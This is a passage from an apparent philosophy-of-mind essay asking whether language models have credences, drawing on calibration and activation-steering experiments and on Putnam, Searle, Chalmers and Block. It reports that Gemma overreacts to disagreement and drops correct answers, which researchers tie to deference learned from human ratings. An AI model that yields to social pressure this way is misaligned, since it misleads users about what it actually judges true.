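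Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this better design in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They gave Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, and recorded the rescaled probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had given the same answer or the opposite one, or withheld that model's answer. They measured Gemma's confidence in its original choice again, even if it had switched. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy.

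Bayes' rule gives the correct response to such advice. Suppose Gemma's confidence is 0.8 and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees. The new confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the other model agrees, Gemma's confidence should be 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. When Gemma could not see its first answer, agreement changed its confidence by about 1.1 times the correct amount on average, but disagreement changed it by 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, a drop that large would take Gemma's confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, so it would abandon an answer it should still prefer. Even advice with an accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, usually made Gemma switch if its initial confidence was below 0.77.

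Gemma nevertheless responded to advice in the right direction, and more accurate advice had a greater effect. It was also less likely to switch when its initial confidence was high. Part of this result may be trivial, because the probabilities that measure the model's confidence also determine its answers. If a model answers "b" with a probability of 0.7 each time it is given a question, and its first answer is "b", there is a 30% chance that its second will be different. The effect of advice is more informative, since it shows that the probabilities respond to a reason for changing them.

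People tend to make the opposite mistake about advice. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people gave other people's opinions less weight than their own, and Ward Edwards's participants changed their estimates too little after drawing chips from a bag. Gemma therefore differs from us in a way that the definition of credence doesn't cover. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, although they note that simple flattery should have made Gemma overvalue agreement as well. Being too deferential would not show that Gemma lacks credences, since a timid student who gives way whenever a classmate objects can still have been confident beforehand.

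Gemma resembled people more closely when its first answer was visible. It changed that answer in 13.1% of trials, compared with 32.5% when the researchers hid it. When there was no advice, showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence, although this gave it no new information about the city. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias in people. The researchers could isolate this bias in a model by deleting its answer from the conversation, whereas a person would remember their answer.

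Gemma was not simply copying the answer it could see. In an easy task about even numbers, it changed its answer in 8.8% of trials when its own first answer was visible, and in 74.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with a wrong one. The bias disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. It persisted with fictitious cities, whose latitudes appeared only in the prompt. Gemma had no human answers about those cities to copy, so this similarity to humans is better evidence than one that could come from repeating human opinions. Gemma could still have picked up a general habit from human conversations, in which people often stand by what they have said.

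### Altering an internal confidence signal

An experiment that changes a model's confidence can show more than one that only observes it. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment after studying when models decline to answer. A model that can decline has a choice like the one Kiani and Shadlen gave monkeys, between a risky answer and a safe reward. GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option questions, then was given them again with a fifth option to decline. It declined 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in the first round.

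GPT-4o's rescaled confidence in the first round was a much better predictor of which questions it would later decline than their difficulty or subject matter. A rise of 0.1 in confidence reduced the probability of declining by about 12 percentage points, though much of the variation remained unexplained. At a confidence of 0.77, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer. A person would have a similar threshold if she considered a wrong answer a little over three times as bad as a right one was good.

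The researchers then told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. This resembles changing the price of the bet on the jars. System C bought the bet at any price, but GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and less often when its first-round confidence was high. Its use of the threshold was far from exact. With both figures in percentage points, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

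1.80 × confidence − 97.6

For a confidence of 80, this gives a threshold of about 46, whereas a perfectly obedient system would have one of 80. DeepSeek weighted its confidence and the threshold almost equally, while Gemma gave more weight to the threshold. All the models tended to decline less often when they were more confident, which is the pattern a credence should produce.

Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to alter confidence directly, because they could change its activations. They took 25 questions on which the probability of Gemma's best answer was much higher than that of declining to answer, and 25 on which the two probabilities were close. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a list of numbers, v. On 500 other questions, they added a small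 multiple of v to the activations at a middle layer or subtracted it.

Without any intervention, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. It declined 66.5% with the largest subtraction and 7.0% with the largest addition. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the largest subtraction to 53.7% with the largest addition, as we would expect of a person who became willing to answer questions she knew less about. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone can provide, because changing the internal state changed what the model did.

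It is less clear that the state was confidence. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L, and declining scores 0. Answering is then the better choice if one's credence in the answer is above L / (1 + L). With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so a person with a credence of 0.7 should decline. She should answer if her credence rises to 0.8, but also if it stays at 0.7 and L falls to 2, which lowers the threshold to 0.67. Adding v to Gemma's activations could have worked by changing either its credence or the weight it gave to wrong answers.

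Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that connects confidence to declining. But they measured the shift by how much the probability of the best answer rose relative to the probability of declining. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it declined exactly when declining was most probable. Their measure of confidence therefore includes part of the decision it is meant to explain.

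The list v has a similar problem. It came from comparing Gemma's best answer with the option of declining, so it may represent readiness to answer as much as confidence in the answer. The researchers chose this comparison because they wanted to capture the form of confidence at work when Gemma decides whether to answer. A cleaner test would be to derive v from questions without an option to decline, and then check whether v affects Gemma's confidence ratings as well as its decisions.

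In all four models, those ratings and the rescaled probability each helped to predict declining, even after controlling for the other. In Gemma, a probe of the activations just before the answer predicted much of the variation in both. The researchers propose that both measures partly reflect one richer internal state. There could instead be two states, each playing part of the role of a credence, with the probe detecting both. On these difficult questions, the same activations separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance. That is poor accuracy, but people can also be confident about obscure subjects for bad reasons.

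The same v works for every question, whereas a credence is confidence in a particular proposition. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the right answer was Sugeno. Adding v might make Gemma more likely to name whichever candidate it already favours. To alter a credence that Sugeno won, researchers would have to change something that affects Gemma's answers to reworded questions about the award, the probabilities of the other candidates and its bets on Sugeno, but not its answers about unrelated subjects.

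## Whether running the right computation is enough

Suppose researchers found a state in a language model that changed its answers, bets and advice about Sugeno's award just as a person's confidence would. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that the model had a credence, because she thinks that carrying out a computation is never enough to have one. She would reject premise 3 of the argument for digital credences, that any system carrying out the right computation has a state with the role of a credence. Putnam, who did much to popularise computationalism, later criticised it.

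### One belief, many programs

Putnam had argued against the identity theory that creatures with different physical make-ups can share a mental state, so it cannot be a physical state. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he uses the same kind of argument against his own earlier view that mental states are computational states. He argues that creatures with different programs can share a belief, so it cannot be a computational state either.

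One model of the mind he discusses is close to the decision theorists' model. A creature gives each sentence of an inner language a degree of confirmation, which it revises by a fixed rule, and its preferences then determine how it acts. But rational creatures could follow different rules. Carnap's rules include a "caution parameter", which sets how much evidence a creature needs before it trusts an observed frequency. With balls of two colours, one such rule gives the probability that the next ball is red as

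(r + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where r is the number of red balls in n draws and λ is the caution parameter. After 8 red balls in 10 draws, a creature with λ = 2 has a credence of 9/12 = 0.75 in red. A creature with λ = 20 has a credence of only 18/30 = 0.6, and would reach 0.75 after 80 red balls in 100 draws. Putnam suggests that a species whose members are hard to injure could afford to be very cautious. Creatures may also differ in what they count as similar cases, and the tables that describe their programs may have no states in common. Yet two of them could both be 75% confident that the next ball will be red.

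A functionalist could reply that the two creatures' states are equivalent without being identical, as the fractions 3/4 and 6/8 are. Putnam once took this view seriously, but he came to think that nobody could define the equivalence. The definition would have to be finite, because an endless list of cases in which creatures share a belief would explain nothing, and it would have to work for any language. To tell whether a Martian word and a Venusian word both refer to electrons, one must understand the Martian and Venusian theories and know how far each is true. A general definition would therefore have to anticipate every theory that any possible creature could hold, including theories too difficult for any human to understand. Putnam compares this with a consequence of Kurt Gödel's work: if a formal system captured everything we count as a mathematical proof, mathematicians could not prove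 that it was sound. He admits that his own argument is not a strict proof.

Putnam's argument is a serious problem for the view that having a certain credence just is being in a certain computational state. But premise 3 can survive if it claims only that at least one computation is enough for the role. Similarly, a bank transfer pays a debt even though nobody can list every possible way to pay one. As a 1991 review in the *Review of Metaphysics* notes, Putnam even allows that particular mental states may depend on computational ones.

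Putnam's change of mind also leaves it more open which physical systems could have credences. He still holds that a robot, a human being and a silicon-based creature could work in much the same way at the right level of description. If they also need not share a program to have the same credences, we cannot conclude that a language model lacks credences just because its procedure differs from ours. Ian Hacking, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1989, suggested that it might disturb cognitive scientists less than they expected, because they worked piecemeal and had never shared Putnam's wish for a single theory of everything.

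### A rock that runs every program

Putnam makes a more radical argument in an appendix to the same book. He claims to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside forces can affect, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A system implements an automaton when its physical states follow one another as the automaton's machine table specifies.

Take an automaton with three states, Low, Middle and High, which stand for credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in rain. Each minute it moves from Low to Middle, from Middle to High, or from High back to Low. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. Light, gravity and radiation keep changing it slightly, so its total physical state, down to the last particle, is never exactly the same twice. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. Then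 define Low as being in s₁ or s₄, Middle as being in s₂ or s₅, and High as being in s₃ or s₆:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
| **Automaton** | Low | Middle | High | Low | Middle | High |

The rock now goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Putnam adds that each state causes the next, since someone who knew the laws of physics, the rock's state at any moment and all the forces acting on its surface could work out what it would do next.

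The same method works for any number of states. If implementing the right automaton of this type were enough to have a credence, the rock would have a credence of 0.5 in rain during the second minute. It would also have a credence of 0.8, because we could just as well have defined High as being in s₂ or s₅.

Putnam accepts that a rock cannot implement an automaton that has to read questions and print answers. But he argues that anything with the right inputs and outputs also has the right inner states, because we can group its physical states to match the automaton's. Functionalism would then imply behaviourism. Two systems that always made the same bets would share all their computational states, and to say that a person and a machine share an inner state would mean only that they behave alike.

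Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam requires too little of an implementation. A machine table specifies what a system would do in each state, including states it never enters. If a hiker had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might never have entered s₂. To predict the rock's next state, Putnam has to know what forces will act on it during the next minute, and its present state does not determine those forces. The table might also include a fourth state, Certain, which leads to High but doesn't occur between 12:00 and 12:06. Putnam's method assigns no physical state to Certain, so nothing about the rock makes it true that it would go from Certain to High.

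Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock that keeps going whatever happens around it, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states count as Low, Middle, High and so on. With the dial at 2, the clock's first state counts as Certain and its second as High. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states can lead to only one other.

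If an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on them. A credence of 0.5 in rain should rise after a forecast of rain and fall after a forecast of sun, but the rock's clock advances in the same way after either. Adding a memory that records every input could repair the argument again. Each history of inputs would then leave the system in a different physical state, and we could group these states to fit any table that produces the same behaviour. For example, if a device that always prints 0 had such a memory and a dial, it would implement a program that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive.

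His solution is to require states made up of parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, the overall state is a list of values, each held by a separate region of the physical system. The table specifies how each part's next value depends on the inputs and the current values of the parts. The system must change as the table specifies from every combination of values, including any that an engineer could produce by changing one part and leaving the others alone. A rock does not gain parts that interact in this way by recording its inputs.

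In theory, one could still group the states to fit any table if every part stored the previous values of all the parts. But a system with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude even these systems, but he leaves that task open. He also concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer can move a stored value around its memory. In a brain or a language model, the same neurons or activations may be involved in many credences. If so, the parts could not correspond to one proposition each, and a credence would have to be a pattern across many smaller parts.

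Chalmers's reply works against the rock example, and it fits the case of System C, which lacked a credence because it would have bought the bet on the jars at any price. But the reply shows only that few systems run any given complex program. Chalmers says the harder task is to show that minds arise from the properties a computational description captures.

### What a computed number is about

A doctor could use System A's program, which gave the left jar a probability of 0.8, to calculate the probability that a patient has an infection. Suppose the patient has a 50% chance of infection before the test and then tests positive, and the test detects 80% of infections and gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy people. The program would perform the same computation, but the 0.8 would now be the probability that the patient is infected. A credence is always in some proposition, and the computation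 alone does not determine which one.

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the best-known argument of this type. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the ones the rules prescribe, and his answers read like those of a fluent speaker. If someone asks whether it will rain, he may hand over characters that mean "probably" without having any opinion about the weather. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man runs the program and understands no Chinese.

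Chalmers replies that the room contains a second system, the marks on paper, which affect one another according to the program with the man's help. He argues that we should expect a second mind to go with this system. Searle answered such replies by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man still wouldn't understand Chinese. But one computer can run two programs at once, so perhaps one man can support two minds that don't share what they know. We can't use the thought experiment to choose between these views, because Chalmers assumes that the right causal organisation produces a mind, which Searle denies, and Searle assumes that the man would know about any understanding his work produced.

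Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, object that the man in Searle's Chinese room would have to search too many rules to keep up a conversation. They conclude that a scientist who received prompt, sensible answers could reasonably infer that the room was intelligent. This is a good reply if the rulebook lists an answer to every question. But if it gives instructions for calculating answers, a computer could follow them quickly, and Searle would say that the computer understands no more than the man does.

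Another reply puts the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with rain and umbrellas. Searle said that the man inside would only receive more symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera. But a neuron in the visual cortex also receives only electrical and chemical signals and doesn't know that they come from an eye. If people can still think about rain, the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot as a whole can't.

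Putnam's Twin Earth story supports the idea that connections with the world matter. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. In 1611, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth each say they are 90% sure there is water in the well. Nothing relevant differs inside their heads, but the woman is talking about H₂O and her double about the other liquid. If someone had secretly filled the woman's well with the liquid from Twin Earth, she would be confident of something false. Hacking notes that this argument depends on Putnam's theory of what words like "water" mean, though many people who are less sure of the theory will accept the conclusion.

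Tyler Burge's *Other Bodies* describes a simpler case that concerns beliefs directly. Alfred correctly believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If someone had given him a different apple, identical on the outside but rotten inside, he would have had a false belief about that apple instead, even though his inner states and dispositions would have been the same.

A defender of digital credences can accept all this by amending premise 3 to require both the right computation and the right connections to the world. Twin Earth doesn't favour brains over chips, because the woman's neurons don't determine what she is thinking about either. The woman and her double are also both 90% confident. They differ in what they are confident of, but the claim that machines can have the same kind of credence as humans is about the attitude. A machine would still need some connection to the world that made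 its credences about something.

### Whether a language model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack what this would require. They argue as follows:

1. A speaker's words have a literal meaning only if she has certain intentions and beliefs about them.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have the right intentions and beliefs.
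3. So their outputs are meaningless.

To support step 1, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she has seen an animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say her statement is false, so it must be about an animal, as she intended. They extend this point to all words, since any string of letters could mean something else in another possible language. The intentions need not be conscious. It is enough if Sita has a concept of the animal that corresponds to the word "bat" and explains why she says it.

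For step 2, they point out that the tokens a model processes are often not meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same numerical code whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or protein data, so nothing in its design indicates that it is dealing with language. They argue that if the model has intentions at all, it intends only to predict tokens.

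The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the network adjusts the token's list of numbers to its context, so the list can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these lists still have many possible interpretations, but so do patterns of neural firing taken by themselves, and people's words still have meanings.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models can borrow meanings from the people whose text they learn from. Suppose Lucy first reads the name "Peano" on a website, which says that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano (Gödel proved it), although she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who used it for him, and language models also get names from such people.

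Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, so a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention would require little, and that nobody has clearly shown that models can't have it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't require this intention. On their view, a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the model would refer to him even when giving another Muhammad his credit score. The objection is good if the model has a single store of information for each name, but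 the model may use context to keep different Muhammads separate.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also offer a test of whether a model's outputs depend on meaning. In their example, a community's language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its texts show the same statistical patterns. A model trained on these texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. But the woman on Earth and her double would also say the same things, and their words have meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that larger differences in meaning would affect people's brains, because people see and touch many of the things they talk about. This distinguishes people from a model trained only on text, but it would not apply in the same way to a digital system with cameras and a body.

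Even if the conclusion about outputs is correct, it does not settle whether a model has credences. A rat may be confident that it chose the right side although it has no words, and a printed forecast can mean that rain is 80% likely without the paper having any confidence. Credence depends on whether the model's inner states are about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons bear on this too, because they deny that a model has any memories about New York to consult when someone asks for directions there. If they are right, no existing language model has a credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, though a digital system with a different design and training might.

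### Biological views of the mind

Searle thought that a machine could have a mind, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He held that anything else with a mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that running a program cannot provide them. He applied this to intentionality, or aboutness, as well as to consciousness, so his view applies directly to credences. He expected the physical chemistry of the brain to explain intentionality, much as the chemistry of water explains why it is liquid, but Putnam remarks that Searle gives no details. Without them, we cannot tell whether a chip could have the necessary powers.

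Recent biological views are mostly narrower. Palminteri and Wu cite work from 2025 by Ned Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth as examples of "meat-first" approaches, which hold that a system must be physically similar to us to some degree before we can attribute consciousness to it. Someone can accept this and still believe in digital credences. To get from consciousness to credence, one needs a further premise:

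1. No digital system can have experiences.
2. Only a system that can have experiences can have credences.
3. So no digital system can have credences.

Searle later argued for something like step 2. He held that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. One of his reasons was that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, if she doesn't know that they are the same. He thought that facts about neurons and behaviour could not capture this difference, because it depends on how things seem to her. A functionalist can reply that the two desires have different effects. For example, if she wants water, she may turn down a bottle labelled "H₂O" and look for a tap.

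Step 2 is hard to test because the creatures that most clearly have credences are also the ones that most clearly have experiences. Finding more of them would not tell us whether credences require experiences. Someone who is 60% sure of step 1, and thinks step 2 is 50% likely if step 1 is true, should be at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% confident that no digital system could have credences. If she rejects step 2, even certainty about step 1 gives her no reason to doubt that digital systems could have credences. A biologist could also object without mentioning experience, as Cao does when she argues that some mental functions may need the chemistry of living cells. The biologist would then have to show that the role of a credence is one of those functions.

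Palminteri and Wu accept computational functionalism, but deny that scientists must find the same computations in a machine as in people before attributing consciousness to it. They propose inferring consciousness from behaviour when attributing it helps to explain and predict what a system does. Physical differences from humans lower the initial probability that the system is conscious, but strong enough evidence can still raise it. They express the inference using Bayes' rule and note that it works for other hidden properties, so one can apply it to credence.

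Suppose someone is 5% confident that a model has credences, and then sees it place sensible bets. If the model would be 90% likely to place such bets with credences and 30% likely without them, because it could be imitating people, her confidence should rise to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%. If imitation and other causes would produce the bets only 1% of the time, her confidence should rise to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0095), or about 83%. The same bets are stronger evidence of credences when the model is less likely to place them without credences.

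## Whether a partial match to human psychology is enough

Human confidence produces more than sensible bets. A woman who is 80% sure it will rain may take an umbrella, but only if she wants to stay dry, believes that umbrellas keep the rain off and remembers where hers is. If she loves getting soaked, the same credence may lead her to leave it at home. A credence of 0.8 doesn't produce any single behaviour, because its effects depend on the person's other mental states. Holists about the mind conclude that a state is a credence only if it belongs to a system that also has desires, perception, memory and the ability to act.

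If holists are right, a confidence signal inside a machine is not enough. Suppose a biologist kept a slice of a rat's orbitofrontal cortex alive in a dish and made its neurons fire as they do when the rat is sure it chose correctly. The slice would not be confident of anything, since it has no choice to make and no water to wait for. A holist would say the same about the signal that researchers altered in Gemma, unless the rest of Gemma supplies what the slice lacks. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) make the related argument that methods for matching a model's internal representations to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to answer the question, and that this research needs behavioural evidence.

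### How much of the theory a system must satisfy

Polger and Shapiro applied holism to language models in *Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again*, a talk they gave at AIH Lab's workshop *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has cognitive states only if it satisfies an overall psychological theory.
2. Language models do not yet satisfy one.
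3. So language models do not yet have cognitive states.

Credences are cognitive states, so it would follow that language models have none. Polger and Shapiro add that theorists foresaw decades ago that machines would produce impressive language, and for that reason required more than language for cognition. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that sceptics made their criteria stricter only after machines had met them.

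In their abstract, Polger and Shapiro say only that theorists dispute the theory's exact contents but broadly agree on its shape. They do not list the parts that language models lack. The obvious candidates are lasting memory, perception, desire and action. Engineers can give a model a camera and a file of notes, but it is harder to say what would give it a desire. Polger and Shapiro consider their general standard more important than their verdict on the models of 2024, and by writing "yet" they leave open the possibility that a later system will meet it.

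Step 1 does not say how much of the theory has to be true of a system. Suppose T is the whole theory. By the method Block used for pain, we can replace its mental words with variables:

x has a credence of 0.8 in rain if and only if there are states F₁, …, Fₙ such that T(F₁, …, Fₙ) is true of x, and x is in F₁.

If T has ten clauses and one of them is false of x, then x has neither this credence nor any of the other states that T defines. This is too strict even for people, since one clause might be false of an unusual person. Lewis suggested requiring only that most of the clauses hold. If eight out of ten were enough, any of 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 combinations of clauses would do. But clauses differ in importance. System C, which bought the bet on the jars at any price, would not have a credence even if it satisfied the other nine clauses.

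People can also lose parts of the usual psychology and keep their credences. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still be sure or unsure of things. Block imagines someone so badly burned that she can communicate only through her brain waves, by thinking exciting thoughts for dots and dull ones for dashes. She can be as confident as before that it is raining. A holist may reply that these people lost one part and kept the others, whereas a language model might lack most of them. That is a good reply, but it implies that a system has to fit only enough of the psychological theory, rather than all of it.

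### Too strict or too loose

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argues that functionalists cannot correctly specify how closely a system must match human psychology to have mental states. He calls a theory chauvinist if it denies mental states to systems that have them, and liberal if it attributes them to systems that don't. In his view, every version of functionalism that avoids liberalism is chauvinist.

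A role that includes everything psychologists know about people would be chauvinist. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and study our science journals. Psychologists then find that Martian minds rely on memory where ours rely on calculation, or use many axioms and few rules of inference where ours do the opposite. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians think. He also asks whether the theory should cover all mammals, all humans or only humans capable of *Weltschmerz*, a weariness with the world. Babies and crows would fail the strictest version because they don't have *Weltschmerz*.

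If a mental state's functional role is defined too loosely, systems without that state can fill the role. A machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" could satisfy Block's toy theory of pain without feeling any. In another of his examples, a rich man takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges for its financial quantities to affect one another as his own mental states do. If anything can count as an input or an output, the economy would then count as having his psychology, and the fifth time derivative of its balance of payments, for example, might be its credence that it will rain. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy could not have mental states.

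To exclude the economy, functionalists have to say more about inputs and outputs. If they specify arms and legs, they exclude snake-like creatures that might have minds. If they specify nerve signals, they exclude machines. Block objects that if they call the outputs "actions", they use a mental term and give up the aim of defining the mind in non-mental terms. This objection also applies to the argument for digital credences, because its defender describes the inputs of a credence as evidence and its outputs as choices.

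She can partly answer it for evidence. An input is evidence about rain if it is more common, or less common, when rain is coming than when it isn't:

P(input | rain) ≠ P(input | no rain).

This definition uses no mental words, and it fits a wet coat, a satellite picture or a line of text. It excludes Bolivia's finances if they don't vary with the rain, but it doesn't exclude a barometer, so she still needs an account of choice. She might say that an output is a choice if it depends on one state that ranks outcomes and another that tracks how likely each one is. But then she has to say what makes something a ranking.

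She could also stop trying to define credence in non-mental terms. The claim that human and digital credences are the same kind requires them to share explanations and generalisations, and we can discover that things share these before we can define the kind. For example, people sorted gold from other metals long before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

Block's dilemma is also less serious for credence than for pain. He doubts that a body run by tiny men, each following one line of a machine table, would feel anything. But he accepts that a system that matched us in everything scientific psychology covers would share any state within psychology's domain. He thinks we can at least conceive of how psychology could explain believing and desiring, but not of how it could explain the way experiences feel. A complete match to human psychology would therefore probably be enough for credence, so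 the dispute is about systems that match it only in part.

Block considers a "universal psychology" that would cover every creature with a mind. Psychologists would start with the creatures they already believe to have minds and look for laws that hold for most of them. He says his dilemma would disappear if such a science were possible, but that we cannot tell whether it is. It might also need new concepts, including a family of "belieflike" ones. If a person's confidence and a machine's fell under different concepts in this family, the machine would have a schmedence rather than a credence, but this could still be a mental state.

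### Requirements short of the whole theory

Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of the two. In their 2024 draft, they wrote that a system with both would have beliefs and desires.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows why representation alone is not enough for human-like credence. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a board. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability. Probes of its activations could then identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board. This is good evidence that the model represented the board, but its training rewarded it only for predicting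 the next move, so it could represent a winning position without preferring it to a losing one. A player who is 80% sure that a move will win has a reason to make it, whereas a state of the model that tracked the chance of winning might not affect its moves at all.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but that the evidence about action is inconclusive. They think the main question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Its behaviour in games suggests that they may be. Their view comes closest to defending the same-kind claim, because they ask whether belief and desire explain what these systems do or are "at best an elaborate metaphor". A system that met the requirements for both representation and action would have beliefs by the standards of our existing theories. It might still not have credences,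 because it could meet both requirements by sorting statements into true and false, without any degrees in between. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that there may be no determinate fact about whether our concepts apply to language models.

Shevlin (2026) argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that mental concepts differ in how much they require of a system's inner workings. By some estimates, about 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well on tasks such as mentally rotating objects. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery "deep" because they require a particular mechanism, and calls concepts that don't "shallow". In English, "fly" is shallow, since birds, helicopters and rockets all fly, but "swim" is deep, since few people would say that a submarine swims. He thinks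 belief and desire are relatively shallow and nausea is deep.

The way people use a word is not enough to show that the things it describes form a scientific kind. Shevlin largely accepts this, and notes that the difference between "swim" and "fly" does not matter in fluid mechanics. He makes a better argument from eyes. The light-detecting cells of vertebrates work differently from those of many invertebrates. A biologist studying vertebrate vision would include the mechanism in her account, while one studying vision in animals generally would look for something more abstract. Likewise, a psychologist might find a kind that includes both human beliefs and the corresponding states of language models, even if the models lack much that is typical of human belief. Shevlin says he is not arguing that language models have beliefs in the same sense as humans, and he allows that the search for a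 common kind could fail, so his view leaves the same-kind claim open.

Shevlin also suggests that belief comes in degrees along many dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how widely it combines with other states and how much emotion it carries. These degrees are different from degrees of confidence. A machine's state could represent rain as 95% likely but be only slightly credence-like, because it affects nothing except a number on a screen. If he is right, there may be no sharp line between a credence and a schmedence. We could still ask whether two states are alike on the dimensions that matter for a given explanation. Emotion, for example, matters for explaining why people resent criticism of their religion, but much less for explaining why they check a train time.

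Keeling and colleagues, including Shevlin, defend "modest inflationism". They hold that our habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots gives us some justification for doing so, though further evidence can defeat that justification. On their view, the machine's states need not be equivalent to ours, just as we can say a dog believes its owner is at the door without supposing that its belief is realised exactly as ours would be.

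The comparison with animals is compatible with two claims. The dog might have the same kind of belief as its owner with a different realiser, as multiple realisability allows, or it might have a state of another kind that is similar enough for us to call it a belief. Modest inflationism is true in either case, so defending the same-kind claim requires a further argument. Someone who settles for modest inflationism accepts only that the machine has mental states, and these may include schmedences.

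Keeling and colleagues give her a useful reply to the objection that a model which fails some test of a mental capacity cannot have that capacity. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. The mistake is then more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Researchers similarly have to check that a model understood the question and had access to the evidence before concluding that it lacks part of the credence role.

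### A crow, a weather program and an agent

The following checklist covers the main parts of the role of a credence. The agent is a program that gives a language model tools, such as a web browser, and a file for keeping notes.

| | Crow | Weather program | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responds to evidence** | sights, sounds, past rewards | readings of pressure, wind and temperature | text, images, search results |
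| **Affects other credences** | about food, rivals and danger | about the weather only | on almost any subject, though unevenly |
| **Works with a ranking of outcomes** | wants food and safety | no | pursues goals that users set |
| **Guides action** | foraging, hiding food, fleeing | no | messages, searches, purchases |
| **Lasts over time** | for weeks or more | until the next forecast | as long as the conversation or the notes |

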